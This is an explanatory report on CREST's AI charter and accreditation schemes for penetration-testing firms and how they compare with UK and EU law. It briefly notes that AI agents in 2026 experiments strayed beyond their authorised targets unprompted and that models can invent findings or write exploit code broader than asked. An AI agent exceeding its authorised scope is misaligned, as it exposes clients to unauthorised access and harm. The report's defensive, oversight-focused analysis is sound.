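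Other pledges have at least given outsiders something specific to check. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency launched its Secure by Design pledge for software makers in May 2024. Signatories aimed to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as reducing the use of default passwords. The pledge was not legally binding and companies reported on their own progress, but anyone could look up, for example, whether a signatory had published a policy for people who report vulnerabilities.

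The UK's Cyber Resilience Pledge is also voluntary, and GovConExec reports that its signatories are expected to take three actions. A clothing industry charter from SLCP (2025), a programme for assessing working conditions in factories, is stricter. Its signatories must meet a set of undertakings within 12 months and, to keep their status, complete a survey at least once every three cycles where it applies to them.

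| Pledge | Who signs | What they promise | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST AI Charter | Security firms and other interested organisations | Public support for nine principles | Reputation; CREST lists no checks |
| UK Cyber Resilience Pledge | Organisations that volunteer | Three actions | Voluntary, but the actions are specific |
| US Secure by Design pledge | Software makers | Measurable progress on seven goals within a year | Public reports by the companies themselves |
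| SLCP charter | Manufacturers, brands, retailers and agents | Undertakings within 12 months and regular surveys | Possible loss of signatory status |

CREST could borrow from these pledges without turning the charter into an audit. It could ask each signatory to publish one page a year on how it applies the nine principles, and remove firms that don't. A careless firm could still write a misleading page, but a client, a competitor or Trading Standards could check its specific claims.

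## How does CREST's accreditation check a firm's use of AI?

CREST checks a firm's use of AI mainly by reviewing the policies, procedures and other evidence that the firm submits, although it can also visit the firm. It opened this assessment on 28 July 2026, less than seven weeks after announcing the charter, and added two parts to its standards. Domain 7 covers how a firm governs AI across its business, and Annex B covers how testers use AI in a penetration test. Simpson (2026) described the change as a move from voluntary commitments to "independently verifiable assurance". Signing the charter only requires a firm to declare its support for nine principles, not to show CREST how it works.

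### From application to renewal

According to CREST's *Accreditation overview*, a firm that wants to join first registers its interest and signs a non-disclosure agreement. It then completes a general form and one for each service, such as penetration testing or incident response. It uploads documents, including proof of insurance, sample contracts and its procedures for quality, information security and complaints. CREST charges an application fee and gives feedback within six weeks. A firm that falls short has 90 days to resubmit at no extra cost. A successful firm pays an annual fee and becomes a member for one year.

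CREST reserves the right to audit a firm on site, so an assessor may approve an application without watching anybody work. The assessor can still spot a careless firm from its documents. If a firm says that a tester checks every AI finding, the assessor can ask for the checklist and see whether it would catch a finding that the AI invented. But a good checklist doesn't prove that anyone uses it. Logs from real tests would be better evidence, but CREST's general list of documents doesn't mention them. That list appears to be older than the AI requirements, so CREST may now ask for more.

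CREST requires contractors to agree in writing to follow the firm's approved procedures, so a firm that bans personal AI accounts has to hold its freelancers to the ban as well. This matters because a freelance tester may be used to pasting scan results into a personal chatbot account.

AI tools can change a lot in the year between renewals. An assessor who had approved the hospital provider's documents in May might not have learned until the following spring that the provider switched to Fable 5 in June.

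### What counts as "material" use of AI?

*How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?* explains both additions in some detail. Its author, Denis Kucinic, is vice-president of operations at Packetlabs, one of the first firms to gain the new accreditation, so the article is partly an advertisement. Clients can check it against CREST's standards, which CREST emails to anyone who completes a short form.

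Domain 7 applies wherever a firm's use of AI could affect a client's confidentiality, the service, the material the client receives, legal obligations or professional judgement. The firm needs a policy on approved uses, a way to stop staff using unauthorised tools, and arrangements for oversight. Staff must also understand what AI does well and badly.

Kucinic reports that CREST counts AI use as "material" whenever the AI processes, generates or even just summarises client information, passwords and other credentials, logs, screenshots, source code, evidence of vulnerabilities or information about the client's systems.

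This definition settles some cases that the charter leaves to each firm's judgement. Asking a chatbot to tidy the English in the hospital's draft report is material, because the draft contains evidence of vulnerabilities. So is using an AI service to transcribe the planning meeting, where the hospital's staff discuss their weakest systems. It is still unclear whether asking a chatbot how a piece of hospital software works is material if the tester doesn't name the hospital. The software's name is arguably information about the client's systems, but the chatbot's owner would learn very little from it.

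### Is Domain 7 optional?

Kucinic calls only Annex B optional and describes Domain 7 as part of the baseline. Press coverage gives the impression that all of the new requirements are optional. Poireault called them "optional add-on requirements" for providers that want to demonstrate responsible use of AI in their businesses and services.

CREST's own descriptions support Kucinic. Simpson includes Domain 7 in the requirements that CREST "sets for all service providers". CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* lists responsible AI use under the general requirements for companies and Annex B under supplementary annexes. Poireault's term "optional" is therefore correct for Annex B but not for Domain 7.

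In the announcement, Simpson invites firms to apply to have their AI use assessed against both additions, but gives no date by which existing members must meet Domain 7. The natural time to check would be each member's annual renewal. If CREST does that, it will have checked every member against Domain 7 by about the end of July 2027. Domain 7 could then affect far more firms than the charter has, since roughly 400 members had not signed the charter by September.

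### Annex B's six areas

A firm must meet Annex B only if it wants recognition for AI-enabled penetration testing or if its accreditation route requires it. Kucinic divides the annex into six areas, which are easiest to follow with an example in which the hospital's provider applies.

The provider first has to define where AI fits into its testing method, with qualified professionals responsible for the outcome. It could go through its written method stage by stage, noting that AI may sort scan results and draft the report but may not choose which exploit to run. CREST considers people's skills, experience and any qualifications, but doesn't require certificates for company accreditation, so "qualified" probably doesn't mean holding a CREST certificate. The hospital should therefore still ask who will run its test.

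The second area is scope and authorisation. AI must stay within the scope the client approved and can't start unauthorised tests or widen the scope without the client's agreement. The assessor should ask how the provider enforces this, because instructions alone did not keep every AI agent within its targets in the 2026 experiments. A firewall rule would therefore be better evidence than an instruction to the agent.

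Third, the provider must show how it protects test data that passes through AI, including where it stores and processes the data and under which country's laws. Packetlabs processes Canadian clients' data in Canada and American clients' data in approved US regions. If no suitable AI service is available there, its testers do that part of the job without AI. The company also forbids staff to put client data into consumer services such as ChatGPT. The hospital could ask for equally specific promises.

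The fourth area, control of AI-generated offensive content, has no direct counterpart among the charter's nine principles. Offensive content means material for an attack, such as exploit code or a deceptive email. Firms have to prevent unsafe or uncontrolled offensive content from reaching live systems. For example, a tester who wants to show that one patient can open another's letter might ask a model for a script that opens a single letter belonging to a dummy account, but the model writes one that opens letters 1 to 50,000. Running it would expose every patient's correspondence and might crash the portal. The provider could have a second tester read the code, try it on a copy of the portal and limit how many requests it can send.

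Kucinic considers the fifth area, validation, perhaps the most important. AI alone can't decide which findings go into the report. Qualified testers have to confirm that each weakness exists, judge whether an attacker could exploit it, rate its severity and decide which weaknesses the client should fix first. These checks can catch findings the AI invented but not weaknesses it missed, so the provider still needs people to test some of the portal themselves.

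Finally, an expert must review every report, including its advice on repairs, before the client sees it. A model might correctly describe a flaw in the portal's login software but recommend an update that also stops doctors from logging in. A tester who had read the hospital's notes on its systems could catch the mistake.

According to Kucinic, Annex B also excludes fully autonomous offensive AI and requires human supervision. It is therefore stricter than the charter, but Kucinic doesn't mention how many agents one person may supervise. It is also unclear whether an accredited firm may sell autonomous attacks as a service outside the accreditation. A client should ask whether the accreditation covers the test it is buying.

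Kucinic first writes that Packetlabs changed only its documentation to meet the new standards, but later mentions revised internal policies and two added controls: direct supervision of AI-assisted testing and manual validation of every AI output. If the later passages are accurate, the standards changed at least some of the company's practice. Packetlabs lets clients ask for a test without AI, which the charter doesn't promise, but it recalculates the price first.

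### Testing a client's AI

On 25 August 2026, CREST launched another accreditation, Security Testing of AI, for firms that test clients' AI systems. If the hospital added a chatbot to its portal, it might hire such a firm to check whether a patient could use the chatbot to see another patient's appointments. Domain 7 and Annex B would cover any AI the testers used in this work, but not whether the testers understood chatbots.

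Tarre reports that CREST assesses these firms on their expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind their conclusions. The firms' tests have to cover the whole system around a model. The hospital's chatbot might refuse every improper request when tested alone, yet still leak appointments because the program that fetches patients' records doesn't check who is asking.

According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, firms outside CREST's membership can apply, but every applicant must hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time.

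| | Domain 7 | Annex B | Security Testing of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What CREST assesses | How a firm governs its own use of AI | How testers use AI in a penetration test | Whether a firm can test a client's AI |
| Who has to meet it | All accredited firms | Firms that choose it or whose accreditation route requires it | Firms that choose it |
| Applications opened | 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 25 August 2026 |
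| First accredited firms | No separate list | Ten by 3 September | Four by 11 November |

Salivio (2026), in *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*, lists the first four firms: Capture The Bug (founded in New Zealand), Cyberis Reply and CyberLab (both from the UK), and Swarmnetics (from Singapore). Salivio points out that accrediting a tester doesn't make the AI it tests secure, because the client still has to fix any flaws the tester finds.

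None of the four was among the first ten firms accredited under Annex B. A client that wants both kinds of assurance should therefore check for both accreditations, whose names are easy to confuse.

### Which firms have the AI-enabled testing accreditation?

More than 50 members, about a tenth of CREST's membership, had begun the process by launch day, but none had finished. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told Poireault that he expected the first accreditation within a month, and that it would "not be as meaningful" if members took a few more months to finish.

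By 3 September, ten firms had been accredited, according to Poireault: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. They are in seven countries, according to Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing*. Ten is still the latest published total, about 2% of CREST's members and less than a fifth of those that had started by July.

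These firms finished within 37 days of the launch, although CREST normally allows six weeks just to give its first feedback. The assessment wasn't necessarily lenient, since the firms may have started before the launch and CREST would already have had other documents from any existing members. But 37 days leaves little time to observe how a firm uses AI on several clients' systems.

Packetlabs has signed the charter, but it is unclear how many of the other nine firms have. CREST doesn't mention signing as a condition in its launch announcement, so a firm could probably gain the accreditation without it. For a client choosing a penetration tester, the accreditation is much better evidence than the signature.

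CREST has also promised AI requirements for four other services: security operations, incident response, threat intelligence and threat-led penetration testing. Its AI Hub lists all four as coming soon, and there was no public sign by early December 2026 that any had opened. A bank that hires a security operations centre can therefore rely on Domain 7 at most. It can't yet ask for an accreditation that covers how the centre's AI sorts alerts or disconnects machines.

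### What happens when a client complains

Benson told Poireault that the accreditation, unlike a voluntary agreement, lets CREST "take action and enforce compliance". CREST expects a firm to do what it wrote in its accreditation application, and checks complaints against that application as well as against its code of conduct. If the hospital's provider wrote that a tester validates every AI finding, the hospital could complain about a finding that nobody had validated.

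The hospital would first have to try to settle the matter with the provider. Under CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025), it could then email CREST if the provider had referred to CREST in connection with the work. CREST acknowledges a complaint within three working days and expects to deal with most within eight weeks. Its head of governance and legal investigates, and its chief executive oversees the process. The provider receives CREST's initial view and can respond with evidence. CREST then sets out what the provider must do and by when.

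This gives the hospital an option that the charter lacks, but the provider has considerable influence over it. Both sides must agree to the process before CREST applies it. However, members promise to give CREST the information it needs for an investigation, so a provider that refused to cooperate would be breaking another commitment. CREST may also ask outside experts to review its recommendations, but the provider and the hospital must approve the experts. CREST then agrees the final recommendations with the provider.

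The procedure doesn't provide for fines, so suspension and expulsion are CREST's strongest penalties. The procedure also excludes companies on CREST's Pathway scheme, even though they sign the code of conduct. CREST only considers feedback about those companies when it reviews their progress.

CREST promises not to give outsiders information from an investigation, although it may tell "appropriate third parties" about an expulsion. If five hospitals complained about the same provider's AI and CREST ordered improvements each time, a sixth hospital would probably never hear of it. Clients therefore can't treat a lack of known complaints as evidence that accredited firms follow the rules.

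### How independent is CREST?

CREST's assessment is independent in that a firm doesn't assess itself. It is less independent of the security industry, since CREST writes the standards, assesses firms against them and disciplines its members, who pay it fees and elect its Council.

Providers also helped write the AI requirements through CREST's AI Working Group. CREST lists William Wright of Closed Door Security as a contributor, and he praised the new standard in CREST's launch announcement. Closed Door Security was one of the first ten firms to meet the standard. None of the other nine is on the list of contributing companies.

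CREST's *Conflict of Interest & Impartiality Policy* (2025) recognises that CREST's source of revenue can threaten its impartiality. A body funded partly by membership fees loses money whenever it rejects or expels a firm. Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* reports that Ian Glover, then CREST's president, said in 2021 that all members paid the same fee regardless of size, partly to avoid such conflicts. If that is still true, expelling one of 500 members would cost CREST only 0.2% of its membership fees. A large firm could still bring CREST more money if it sends many employees to take CREST's exams.

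Other safeguards separate the assessors from the firms. CREST makes its senior staff responsible for the accreditation process and has them review possible conflicts of interest every quarter. CREST is not allowed to help design or run its members' management systems, so it can't sell a firm advice on passing and then assess that firm.

Members regain influence when CREST wants to suspend or expel a firm, because the firm can appeal to CREST's International Council. The managers who made the original decision take no part in the appeal. A Council member who works for another security company might be lenient because their own firm could later face the same penalty, or might want a competitor removed.

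### The NCC Group investigation

The best-documented test of CREST's discipline began in August 2020, when files about two of its exams appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Some carried the branding of NCC Group, which later became a founding signatory of the charter. Vumetric's *CREST exam cheat-sheet scandal* (2020), a repost of a Register article, reports that the files included "cheat sheets" to help candidates pass.

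CREST had a conflict of interest because the chair of its British arm, Mark Turner, was also a director at NCC Group. Turner stepped aside, and CREST appointed a former police officer to investigate. Glover told Muncaster that the investigator had no previous connection with CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. The investigator reviewed about 400 files, found concerning content in 25 of them and interviewed 22 people. The National Cyber Security Centre was also involved.

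In May 2021, CREST said it would not publish the investigator's full report, because it contained information people had given in confidence. Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) describes an angry reaction among security professionals. CREST published its final statement that August, with a report of its conclusions.

PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* reports CREST's finding that some NCC Group employees and candidates broke its code of conduct and non-disclosure agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. CREST held the company "vicariously responsible" as their employer. Nobody established who had put the files online, and CREST found no sign that NCC Group's candidates had benefited from them in their exams.

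NCC Group (2021) accepted CREST's requirements and said it had already improved its processes. It stressed that the breaches had not continued after 2014 and that CREST's investigation had found no evidence that the company knew about or condoned them.

NCC Group kept its membership because CREST decided that the case fell below its threshold for expulsion. CREST imposed new security and process requirements instead. A panel of NCC Group's industry peers, elected to CREST's executive by its members, examined the investigator's report and made the recommendations. Glover called the response "entirely proportionate". Brian Honan, founder of the security company BH Consulting, told Muncaster that the industry didn't hold individuals, companies and certification bodies accountable for bad behaviour.

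The case shows that CREST was willing to investigate a prominent member and publish a finding against it. The penalty is harder for outsiders to judge, because the evidence stayed confidential and representatives of other security companies recommended the penalty. Expulsion would have been severe for breaches that the company apparently hadn't known about.

The late discovery of the breaches is more worrying for AI. They surfaced more than five years after they ended, once the files were online, and nothing suggests that CREST's yearly checks had picked them up. A tester who pastes a client's passwords into a personal chatbot account would be at least as hard to catch, because the firm's documents would look the same. After the NCC Group case, CREST began asking members for declarations about their training material. A similar declaration about AI would give CREST something to hold a firm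 to, but a firm could sign it in good faith without knowing what its testers were doing.

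## Which laws and official standards already cover these firms?

Security providers in Britain and the EU have legal duties that overlap with most of the charter's nine principles. Data protection law controls what they may send to AI companies, and computer misuse law makes it a crime to attack a system knowingly without permission. The EU also regulates the security of larger providers, and in early December 2026 the UK was close to doing the same. CREST hopes the charter will make regulation "less necessary", but signing it does not exempt a firm from any of these laws. The charter adds most in areas these laws do not cover, such as AI that handles no personal data.

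### Personal data sent to an AI company

Data protection law applies when testers handle information about identifiable people. In the hospital example, the hospital is the "controller", because it decides why and how to use its patients' data. The provider is normally a "processor", which handles the data on the hospital's behalf. If the testers send a patient's page to Anthropic, Anthropic becomes another processor.

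Article 28 of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, forbids a processor to use another processor without the controller's written authorisation. For example, a cybersecurity provider that processes personal data for a hospital needs the hospital's permission before it uses an AI company to process that data. The hospital can approve each company by name or give general permission. If the permission is general, the provider must tell the hospital before adding a new company, so that the hospital can object. The provider must also impose the same data protection duties on the AI company by contract, and it remains fully liable to the hospital if the AI company fails to meet them. The EU's GDPR contains the same rules.

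This is stricter than the charter's transparency principle. A provider that first mentioned Anthropic in its final report might have kept to the charter, but would have broken the law if the hospital had never authorised Anthropic.

The testers' switch from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 brought in no new company, so the rule on further processors would not apply. If the provider had moved the work to Amazon's Bedrock service instead, it would have needed authorisation for Amazon. A processor must also follow the controller's documented instructions, so if the hospital had written that no AI company may store its patients' data, the provider broke the law when it turned on 30-day storage.

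The law is also stricter than CREST on training models with client data. Under the GDPR, a processor that uses patients' data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Health data has extra protection, so a security firm would struggle to find a legal basis for training on it.

Sending personal data from England to a server in the United States requires a recognised safeguard, such as approved contract terms. If the provider leaks personal data, it must tell the hospital without undue delay. The hospital then normally has 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. These duties partly fill the gap CREST left on incident reporting. Breaking the rules on processors can cost a firm up to £8.7 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

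Much of what testers handle isn't personal data, though. A list of open ports or a description of a flaw in the portal's login page identifies nobody, but it could be worth more to a criminal than a patient's address. Data protection law doesn't stop a tester from pasting such information into a chatbot. The CREST charter's principle on data handling does cover it, because it applies to all client data, and a well-drafted confidentiality clause would cover it too.

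### When leaving the scope is a crime

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts done with intent to impair a computer, or with recklessness about impairing it, and carries a sentence of up to ten years. A client's written permission distinguishes a penetration test from these offences.

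Only someone who controls access to a system can authorise a test of it. If another company runs a hospital's prescribing system, the hospital's signature may not be enough.

Both offences also depend on what the person knew. If an AI agent follows a link from the portal into the prescribing system while the tester believes it is still on the portal, the tester has probably committed no crime, and nobody can prosecute the agent. If the tester notices and lets the agent continue, the tester can no longer use ignorance as a defence. It is less clear how a court would treat a tester who deliberately avoided checking what the agent was doing.

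The Act therefore punishes people who knowingly go too far, but it doesn't require firms to install the firewall rule that would keep an agent on the portal. The charter's principle on boundaries does commit firms to such technical measures. This is a useful addition because the agents that strayed in the 2026 experiments did so without anyone telling them to.

### The EU's NIS2 directive

NIS2, an EU directive adopted in 2022, sets cybersecurity duties for important organisations, including "managed security service providers". Its preamble lists penetration testing and incident response as examples of their work. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many missed the deadline. NIS2 generally applies to firms with at least 50 employees, and to smaller ones whose annual turnover and assets both exceed €10 million.

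A firm in scope must manage its security risks, including those from its suppliers and the software it develops, and plan how to keep its services running. It must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Its directors must approve and oversee the security measures, and can be liable if they don't. The maximum fine for a large provider is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A British provider that sells these services in the EU without an office there must appoint a representative in a member state.

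These duties apply to AI, though they aren't specific to it. If a security operations centre relies on one model to sort its alerts, the firm has to plan for losing that model as a continuity risk. By contrast, the same firm could decide under the charter's resilience principle that no fallback was "practical".

The EU's NIS2 directive requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, loose wording much like the CREST charter's. Under NIS2, however, a regulator that disagrees with a firm about what is proportionate can fine it.

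### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain's equivalent rules are weaker for now. *Cyber security and resilience network and information systems* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 as the UK's only cross-sector cyber regulation. The regulations don't cover managed service providers, which run or monitor other organisations' IT. In 2024, attackers reached the Ministry of Defence's payroll through one such provider, putting the data of about 270,000 serving personnel, reservists and veterans at risk.

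The government's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would amend the 2018 regulations to cover these firms. It was not yet law in early December 2026. On 24 November, the House of Commons considered changes made by the House of Lords and rejected one by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' record of the vote. The Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

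Whether the Bill covers a security firm depends on its size and what it sells. The trade site Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus* says the Bill will cover large and medium providers, and gives cyber security services as an example. Under the definition in Solicitors Journal's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a managed service is one that an organisation provides to another using network and information services, with a connection or other access to the customer's systems. The service must also relate to the ongoing management, support, administration or monitoring of IT, which can include cyber security work.

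A security operations centre that watches a hospital's network around the clock easily fits this description. A two-week penetration test probably doesn't, because it isn't ongoing. Continuous testing by subscription, which CovertSwarm and Claranet sell, falls in between. If AI makes continuous testing cheap enough to replace the annual test, more testing firms could come under the law because their product has changed.

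The law firm Travers Smith explains in *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that firms in scope would be regulated by the Information Commission, the ICO's future name. According to Business Quarter, they would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, deadlines like those in NIS2. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would receive both. Firms would have to report some serious compromises even if no service had stopped working. After the fuller report, they would have to identify the customers that the incident had probably harmed, tell them about it and keep them informed.

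A hospital might wait three days or more to hear from its provider, so it would still be better off with a contract that requires notice within 24 hours. But a legal duty to tell customers would require much more than the charter does.

The government has also been adding AI to the Bill. On 12 October, the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that he would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later, the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. That consultation would be an obvious place for CREST to put forward its principles.

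### Tests of banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025. Regulators select the more important firms, which must normally carry out threat-led penetration tests on live systems at least every three years. DORA binds the financial firms, but they may hire only testers who meet DORA's conditions. External testers need proven expertise, professional indemnity insurance and independent assurance that they manage the risks of testing properly.

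They must also either be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a "formal code of conduct or ethical framework". The charter would be a poor candidate for the second option, but CREST's binding code of conduct is a better one.

DORA has no special rules for AI in these tests, but one of its clauses is directly relevant. The bank's contract with its testers must ensure that handling the test results, including generating, storing, drafting and destroying them, creates no risk for the bank. A tester who asks a cloud model to draft the report does at least two of these things.

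In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have used a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The Bank of England's 2024 guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, describes a test that regulators lead from start to finish. A bank usually takes part because its regulator asks it to, sometimes after an incident. It must hire an accredited company to research likely attackers and an accredited company to imitate them.

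The guide's description of the process and everyone's duties contains no rule on AI, but the guide's secrecy rules still matter. Only a small control group inside the bank may know about the test, and the group must tell the regulator immediately if it suspects a leak. A tester who types the bank's name and the planned attack into a cloud chatbot has shared both with an outside company. It would be safest to ask the control group first.

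CREST is the accreditation body for CBEST. The AI requirements it has promised for threat-led testing could therefore reach British banks without a new law if the regulators made them a condition of the scheme. This route to official status is more direct than the charter's.

### Tests of government systems

CHECK is the NCSC's scheme for approving penetration testers. According to the NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*, it is meant for central government, other public bodies and critical national infrastructure. An NHS hospital is a public body, so it might well choose a CHECK company to test its patient portal.

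The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) has no rules on AI. It mentions language models only in two footnotes, where the NCSC says it based its definitions of terms such as "port scanning" on the output of a model from the AI company Perplexity. But several of its general rules are stricter than CREST's principles, and a provider would find it hard to use AI without those rules applying.

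CHECK testers may not remove sensitive client data from the customer's network unless it will form part of the report, and the report may not contain personal information, passwords or anything else the customer considers sensitive. These rules almost never allow a tester to send a patient's letter to a cloud model. The tester could remove the patient's details first or run a model inside the hospital's network.

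CHECK's staffing rules would limit the use of AI agents. A CHECK team may include only security-cleared testers registered with the NCSC, and a named leader is responsible for everything the team does. An agent can't be registered or cleared, so it can only count as a tool. The provider must describe its tools to the customer at the planning meeting, so that the customer understands they are safe and come from trusted sources. It must also discuss any additional tool with the customer before using it. If a new model counts as a new tool, the hospital's testers would have needed to discuss Fable 5 with the hospital on Wednesday morning, before they switched. The customer must also know which specific tests are under way, which is hard to arrange if an agent runs one every few seconds.

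CHECK companies may use automated scanners, but the NCSC warns that "heavy reliance" on them without enough interpretation falls short of the standard. Testers must also confirm, whenever possible, that each weakness exists. These rules predate the charter by more than 18 months, and a report full of findings invented by an AI model would break them.

The NCSC reviews the standard every autumn and publishes the result the following February. *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* (Cradduck, 2025) lists new professional titles and closer checks on reports among the main changes, but nothing about AI. The next scheduled opportunity to add AI to the standard is February 2027.

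The NCSC has given general advice on using AI to search for vulnerabilities. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to consider how long an AI company keeps their data, which country's laws apply to it and whether a person has checked the results. This advice is close to what CREST asks of providers, but following it is not a condition of CHECK.

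### Voluntary standards for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is the closest match to the principles. It describes a management system for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. A firm following it sets an AI policy, gives named people responsibility, assesses the risks and effects of its AI, and keeps checking and improving the system. An annex lists 38 controls for areas such as data, suppliers and information for customers, and the firm has to justify leaving any of them out. Outside auditors can certify the system.

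A certificate is stronger evidence than a signature on the charter, because an auditor has examined the firm. But the standard also has to suit banks and toy manufacturers, so it contains nothing about staying within the scope of a penetration test or controlling exploit code. An auditor with no security background might not think to ask about either.

The UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice is less relevant to these firms than its name suggests. The *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, a 2024 consultation by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), proposed a voluntary code of basic security requirements for all AI technologies, which the government would then take to an international standards body. The government published the code in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that year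 and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223.

The code and the ETSI standard are about protecting AI systems from attack. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new code* (2025) groups the new kinds of attack into poisoning, which corrupts what a model learns, extraction, which steals the model or its data, and evasion, which uses misleading input to cause errors. A firm could protect its AI testing tool against all of these and still use it on a client's network without telling the client. The code is mainly useful to providers when they build their own tools, and CREST covers that work in its principle on secure development.

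### How the principles compare

The table compares each principle with these laws and standards. In the table, "law" means a binding rule that applies to at least some providers, because NIS2 excludes most small firms and data protection law covers only personal data.

| Principle | Already law | Voluntary or official standard | What CREST adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability and governance | Partly: NIS2 makes directors responsible for security | ISO/IEC 42001 | Little |
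| 2. Transparency of use | Only for personal data that goes to an AI company | ISO/IEC 42001 in part; CHECK, for tools | Telling clients about other relevant AI use |
| 3. Documentation and auditability | Partly: records of how firms handle personal data | ISO/IEC 42001; CHECK, for confirming findings | Tracing AI-assisted conclusions to evidence |
| 4. Boundaries and control | Knowingly leaving the scope can be a crime | CHECK, for accountable team leaders | Competent oversight of AI, and measures against accidents |
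| 5. Data handling | Mostly, for personal data | CHECK | The same care for technical data |
| 6. Security and confidentiality | Mostly: data protection law and NIS2 | CHECK | Naming prompts and AI outputs as things to protect |
| 7. Secure development | Partly: NIS2 | UK code and ETSI standard | Little |
| 8. Supply chain assurance | Partly: NIS2 and data protection law | ISO/IEC 42001 | Telling clients which AI suppliers the work depends on |
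| 9. Resilience | Partly: NIS2 | None of these in detail | A fallback for AI, and openness about disruption |

None of the charter's principles is entirely new, and CREST itself describes the charter's themes as increasingly recognised across sectors and international frameworks. The charter adds to existing rules by applying familiar duties to AI in security work and extending them to small firms and non-personal information. NIS2 and the UK Bill would probably leave out a ten-person testing company in Leeds, for example, and for that company the charter covers a good deal that no regulator does.

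### Will regulators rely on the charter?

CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told Poireault that he would welcome regulators "supporting and signposting" the principles. The launch coverage named no regulator, government or large buyer that had done so. A bank or ministry may have copied the principles into a tender without announcing it, since tenders often stay private. DSIT's September bulletin for the industry, *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), has headings for the UK government's own Cyber Resilience Pledge and Cyber Essentials certificate but not for CREST's charter.

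Benson makes a good argument for common standards. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) describes security chiefs dealing with overlapping British and European rules. Using the same AI records for both would make it easier to comply with the law, which was CREST's other hope.

The charter is unlikely to make regulation unnecessary. An expert quoted by the London defence think tank RUSI in *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* (2026) says British cyber policy tends to move from research to a code of practice, then to a voluntary pledge, and finally to regulation. The expert was discussing the government's own pledge, and reasoned that a poor response gives ministers grounds to legislate. By that logic, CREST would need most of the industry to sign its charter to avoid regulation, but the large majority of its own members had not signed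 by September.

The government is also becoming less willing to rely on voluntary measures elsewhere. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the government promised in its October budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable when insecure technology leads to a breach. The proposal is aimed at technology companies, so it may never apply to a firm that only sells tests. A provider that also sells its own AI testing tool has more reason to follow the consultation.
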